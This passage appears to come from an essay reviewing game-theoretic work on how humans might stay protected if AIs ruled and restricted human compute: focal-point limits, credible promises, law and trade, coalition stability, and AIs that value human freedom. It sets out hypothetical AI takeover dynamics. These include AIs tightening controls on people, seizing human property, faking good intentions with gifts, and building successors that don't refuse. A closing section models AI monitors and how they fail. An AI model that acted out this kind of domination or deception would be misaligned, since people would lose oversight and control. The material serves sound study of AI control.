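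A clear line would also be a good defense against salami tactics, which work because no single step is worth a fight. Schelling gave the example of islands. An army on land can always advance another mile, but it can't cross a stretch of water gradually, so a crossing shows that any understanding between the two sides is over. If people and AIs both treated some limit as that kind of line, even a tiny step past it would be alarming. A clear line would also make a strike easier to organize, because everyone would know in advance what should trigger it.

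Goldstein worries that people and AIs may share very few such lines. Limits on war usually apply to both sides, so an army spares the enemy's cities partly to protect its own. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect, and germs can't hurt them. Their data centers may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating symmetry, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. Another idea, which Goldstein takes from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a price list that matches each human city with a compute cluster.

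Goldstein is writing about keeping a war limited, but a peacetime limit on controls would need the same qualities. Suppose the AIs announced that anyone may own as many as 16 chips and that they would never lower the limit. The rule is simple and fairly easy to check, but 16 is not a natural stopping place. Only zero stands out as clearly as 1 does in the guessing game. An AI that wanted a limit of 12 could argue that the difference was trivial, and later say the same about 8.

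Better training methods let the same chips do more each year, so human ability would grow even under a fixed limit on chips. AIs would have to keep lowering the limit to hold that ability constant, or else accept a growing risk.

A limit based on a difference in kind might last longer than a numerical one. For example, the AIs could inspect data centers but never enter homes, or let people run any existing model but not train new ones. The home is already a familiar boundary, so a rule against entering it would probably hold until a home computer could train a dangerous AI. The rule would then protect the kind of training the AIs wanted to prevent.

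The AIs could also pair the two limits. People would stay under the ceiling, the AIs would stay out of their homes, and each side could retaliate if the other broke its limit. If inspectors started entering homes, for example, people could stop declaring their chips. This works only if retaliation hurts the side that broke its limit. In Goldstein's game, going all out against a restrained opponent is worth 0.3, less than the 0.4 from mutual restraint. If the AIs became strong enough to get 0.5 from it, they would break the limit even if they were certain that people would respect it. A focal point wouldn't prevent this, because it only helps two sides that both already want to stop.

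### Could the AIs make a promise that lasts?

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a similar problem between states. If the United States seemed likely to build AI that would let it dominate every other country, its rivals might attack before it did. The United States would therefore have good reason to convince them that it would never use the AI to threaten their survival.

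They identify two difficulties. The power-shift problem is that a penalty for breaking the promise may look large today but trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer and stronger. The type-shift problem is that the country's intentions may change, either because new leaders take over or because the old ones behave differently once they have enormous power.

The second problem can make a promise worthless even if people are certain that the AIs mean it today. Suppose fighting now would set people back by 2, and being crushed later would set them back by 10. In Patell and Guest's model, people should then accept the promise only if the chance that the AIs will change their minds is 20 percent or less.

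A promise is more convincing if the side making it also gives something up. Patell and Guest compare four ways to do this, and the table applies them to AIs that promise not to tighten the limits they impose.

| Type of signal | What the AIs give up | Possible example | Would it restrain AIs that planned to break the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Something now, whatever they do later | A large gift to every town | No |
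| Installment cost | Something later, whatever they do | Paying to run human hospitals each year | No |
| Tying hands | Something later, but only if they break the promise | A public pledge that would ruin their reputation if broken | Only if the loss exceeds the gain |
| Reducible cost | Something now, which they recover by keeping the promise | A deposit of valuable chips | Only if the loss exceeds the gain |

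Gifts are weak evidence of good intentions, because AIs that planned to crush people later would give them too. Such AIs would have even more to gain than harmless ones from keeping people calm in the meantime. The last two signals can make the promise worth keeping even for AIs that would otherwise break it, so people don't need to know which AIs are honest. If breaking the promise would be worth 8 to the AIs, a penalty of 10 is enough to deter them. But if their economy then grew tenfold and breaking it became worth 80, the same penalty would be too small to deter them.

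Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that could stay in place indefinitely. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a place it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, its hosts could seize or destroy the chips. AIs could similarly put some of their own data centers in human towns, where people could destroy the machines but not run anything on them. This would give people leverage without giving them a rival AI.

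The AIs would have to enlarge the deposit as they grew, and people would have to be able to destroy it before the AIs could recover it. Even then, the AIs might refuse, because they would be leaving valuable property with people they mistrust, and a handful of saboteurs could blow it up unprovoked.

A more speculative proposal is to build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The weapon would have to detect whether an attack had happened, and either side might try to fool it. A geographical limit is simpler because a drone needs only its location to follow it. If police drones couldn't operate inside a town's boundary, their design would enforce what would otherwise be only a convention. People would still need to verify that every drone had the restriction and that the AIs weren't building others without it.

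AIs might keep promises better than governments do, because an AI could perhaps hold the same goals for centuries, while a government can change with every election. But Patell and Guest point out that an AI that reliably refuses to help crush a rival might still help design a successor that doesn't refuse. And if people couldn't understand an AI's inner workings, they would have to rely on another AI to tell them that the first AI's goals hadn't changed.

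Patell and Guest are more hopeful about cases where the rivals are unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage, or would want to abuse it. A little reassurance may then be enough, and it may need to last only until the rivals catch up. People under a settled compute denial would have a much harder time, because the AIs would already have the advantage and the denial is meant to keep people from catching up. The United States would also be making its promise to avoid an attack, a motive the AIs would lack if people could no longer hurt them.

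### Peace through law and trade

In *AI rights for human safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is property that its owner can switch off. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's therefore has reason to strike first. Threatening it with further punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. A contract between people and AIs not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

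Their solution is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue over harm. People and AIs could then make a huge number of small deals, such as trading computing time for a cancer drug. Each deal would leave both sides a little better off, and a war would prevent any later deals.

If AIs denied people compute, people would be the ones who needed the rights, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a round to the AIs, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Trading forever is then worth 10. Seizing everything people own would be worth 6 and end the trade, so the AIs do better by trading. If the trade were worth only 0.5 a round, trading forever would be worth 5, and the AIs would do better by seizing everything.

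Mohseni objects that the gains from trade disappear as AIs stop needing people. Salib and Goldstein think that may take longer than many expect. Even if AIs were better than people at every job, their time might be too valuable to spend on some of those jobs. Salib and Goldstein exclude from their argument AIs so capable that they need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

Trade also protects people better against plunder than against tighter compute limits. The AIs could cut people's compute every year and still buy their work. The AIs would lose only to the extent that people with less compute had less to sell. If a cut reduced the value of trade from 1 to 0.95 a round, the AIs would lose 0.5 in total, and they might accept that to be safer from a human-built rival.

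The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader case for law in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). As long as robots are not vastly more capable than people, Hanson argues, what the robots want matters less than whether both sides accept a law that can settle their disputes. If robots can get what they want mainly through trade, people need not care much what it is. Hanson compares people's situation once robots are far more capable to choosing a country to retire in.

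Property law might protect humans from AIs as it protects retired people today. A retired person who produces nothing and could not win a fight can still live on savings, because the law protects everyone's property. Several AIs with different goals would presumably need property law among themselves, and they might not want to weaken it by robbing people.

However, workers have a personal reason to protect retired people because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. AIs could respect each other's property and make an exception for people, without much danger that the exception would spread. The difference between AIs and humans would be an unusually good focal point, and this time it would work against people.

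Mohseni's reply applies to any law, because a law binds only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. If people have lost their leverage, the enforcer could be another AI, and people would then depend on how much that AI cares about them. The only alternative Mohseni sees is a constraint inside the ruling AI, which would be a way of giving it acceptable goals.

Even AIs that cared about people might need laws to keep the others from gradually outvoting them. In Volokh's imaginary vote, a harsh ban passed with 60 percent once a mild one was in force. If the voters had adopted the mild ban and then required a two-thirds majority for any further change, the harsh one would have failed. That rule would also have made the mild ban harder to repeal, and the voters would have had to agree to it before they wanted the harsh ban.

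Some people think AIs' independence could protect humans. According to Mohseni, Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. This argument has some merit, since employers have a reason to break strikes when they depend on the workers, but would lose that reason if robots ran their factories. Rulers have often used force to make people work, and AIs with better workers than humans would not have that motive.

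But the AIs in this scenario restrict compute to prevent rivals, and they would still want to do that if they needed nothing from people. Barnett's argument is therefore a fairly good reason to think that independent AIs wouldn't force people to work, but a poor reason to think that they would let people run large data centers.

### When AIs fear being next

A law needs an enforcer, and the most plausible candidates are the other AIs. They might protect people for purely selfish reasons. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) studies groups that hold power without a constitution to protect their members. Any subgroup with a majority of the power can expel the others, but it can't promise to stop there, so a member who helps to expel someone may be expelled next.

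If all members have nearly the same power, a group of two doesn't last, because the slightly stronger member has just over half of the power and can expel the other. A group of three does last. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because its stronger partner could then expel it.

In a group of four, three members can safely expel the fourth because a group of three is stable, so the fear of being expelled next doesn't protect any particular member. If the survivors divide the gains in proportion to their strength, the strongest member is in the most danger. Suppose the four have 27, 26, 24 and 23 percent of the power. The three weaker members have 73 percent together, and each gets a larger share in that trio than in any other, so they expel the one with 27.

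The same reasoning works for larger groups:

| Number of nearly equal members | Is there a stable subgroup with a majority? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No, because a pair would not last | All three stay |
| 4 | Yes, three members | It shrinks to three |
| 5 | Yes, three members | It shrinks to three |
| 6 | Yes, the three strongest, who have just over half the power | It shrinks to three |
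| 7 | No, three are too few and groups of four to six would not last | All seven stay |

The next stable size is 15, because a stable subgroup of seven has a majority in any group from 8 to 14. Each stable size is twice the one before, plus one.

Now suppose people are one member of such a group, about as strong as each AI in it. If there are six AIs, people are safe, because expelling them would leave six members, three of whom would soon be expelled too, and no AI could be sure of surviving. Three AIs could expel people and still have a stable group, but so could seven, so having more AIs doesn't always protect people better.

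People in the scenario may still matter, even though they are much weaker than any of the AIs. Suppose three AIs have 33, 32 and 31 percent of the power, and people have the other 4. The two weaker AIs can't safely rule as a pair, because the one with 32 would expel the one with 31. If they bring people in, the AI with 31 and people together have 35, which is enough to restrain the AI with 32. The three parties have 67 percent in total, so they can expel the strongest AI. If gains are divided in proportion to power, the two AIs each end up with nearly half of everything instead of about a third.

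People matter here because their 4 percent is larger than the gap between the two AIs. If they had only half a percent, the AI with 32 would outweigh the other two parties combined, so the alliance would collapse. The three AIs would then have no use for people and could exclude them. People need enough power to tip the balance between two AIs, which could be very little if the AIs are evenly matched.

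The example also suggests which AIs would favor denying people compute. The strongest AI has the most to fear from an alliance between people and its rivals, so it would want to take away people's compute early. The two weaker AIs would have a selfish reason to object, but only until people's share fell below the gap. After that, further cuts would meet less opposition than the first.

Such protection can also disappear without any new limits on people. Acemoglu and colleagues show that small changes in power can destabilize some ruling groups but not others. If the AI with a power of 32 grew to 36, it would have more power than its partner and people combined and could expel them both.

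The protection depends on the AIs being unable to make binding promises to one another. If six AIs could bind themselves never to expel any other AI, they could exclude people without fearing for their own places. Being better at keeping promises might help AIs reassure people, but it would also reduce their need for people as insurance against each other.

### AIs that value human freedom

All these protections weaken as people become less useful or less dangerous. An AI that valued human freedom for its own sake would have a reason to stop tightening the restrictions even if people had nothing to offer and could do no damage. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, grants that people can gain a lot by trading with the world economy. But they would gain far more if the world economy were devoted above all to pleasing them.

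Suppose an AI could reduce the danger from human-built rivals by searching every home, and that this reduction was worth 3 to it. If it valued the privacy people would lose at 4, it would not search, even if people were completely helpless.

But an AI could care about people without caring about their freedom. Mohseni reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that AIs will replace people unless the AIs care for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mothers also restrict babies a great deal, for good reasons. An AI devoted to keeping people alive might tighten the compute limits because a badly built rival AI could kill them.

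Training could also make an AI care about the wrong thing. Mohseni considers an AI that cares about a measure, such as people's reported satisfaction, that only partly tracks their welfare. On Mohseni's scale from 0 to 1, an AI with a care of 0.8 for a measure that tracks welfare half as strongly as it should behaves like one with a care of about 0.67 for welfare itself. The error might be worse when an AI denies people compute. People who had grown up under the limits could report being perfectly satisfied with them, so an AI that relied on surveys would have no reason to loosen them.

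One AI that cares about people isn't enough when there are several AIs. In Mohseni's model, every AI that cares about people benefits when another AI gives people resources, so each would rather let the others do it. This is the same collective action problem the strikers have. An AI gives something only if all those that care more have already given everything they have.

An AI might find it easier to defend human freedom than to give people resources. In a balanced group of three AIs, one that objected to a new restriction would be fairly safe, though the other two could still outvote it. They could expel it only by acting together, and the weaker of them would not want to be left alone with the stronger.

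Caring AIs might also become rarer over time, since they give up resources that others keep. Suppose a caring AI leaves people a tenth of its resources, an uncaring one leaves them nothing, and AIs that keep more resources make more copies of themselves. Suppose also that monitors detect 30 percent of the uncaring AIs and take half the resources of each one they detect. An uncaring AI then loses 15 percent on average, which is more than the 10 percent it keeps by leaving people nothing, so uncaring AIs die out. If the monitors detected only 15 percent of them, the average loss would be 7.5 percent, and uncaring AIs would spread.

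Mohseni also considers what happens if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, so that some are uncaring too. With a detection rate that starts at 30 percent, caring AIs can recover as long as fewer than a third of all AIs are uncaring. Above that share, too few honest monitors remain and uncaring AIs take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population. People are the obvious choice, but they would probably need a lot of compute to monitor AIs.
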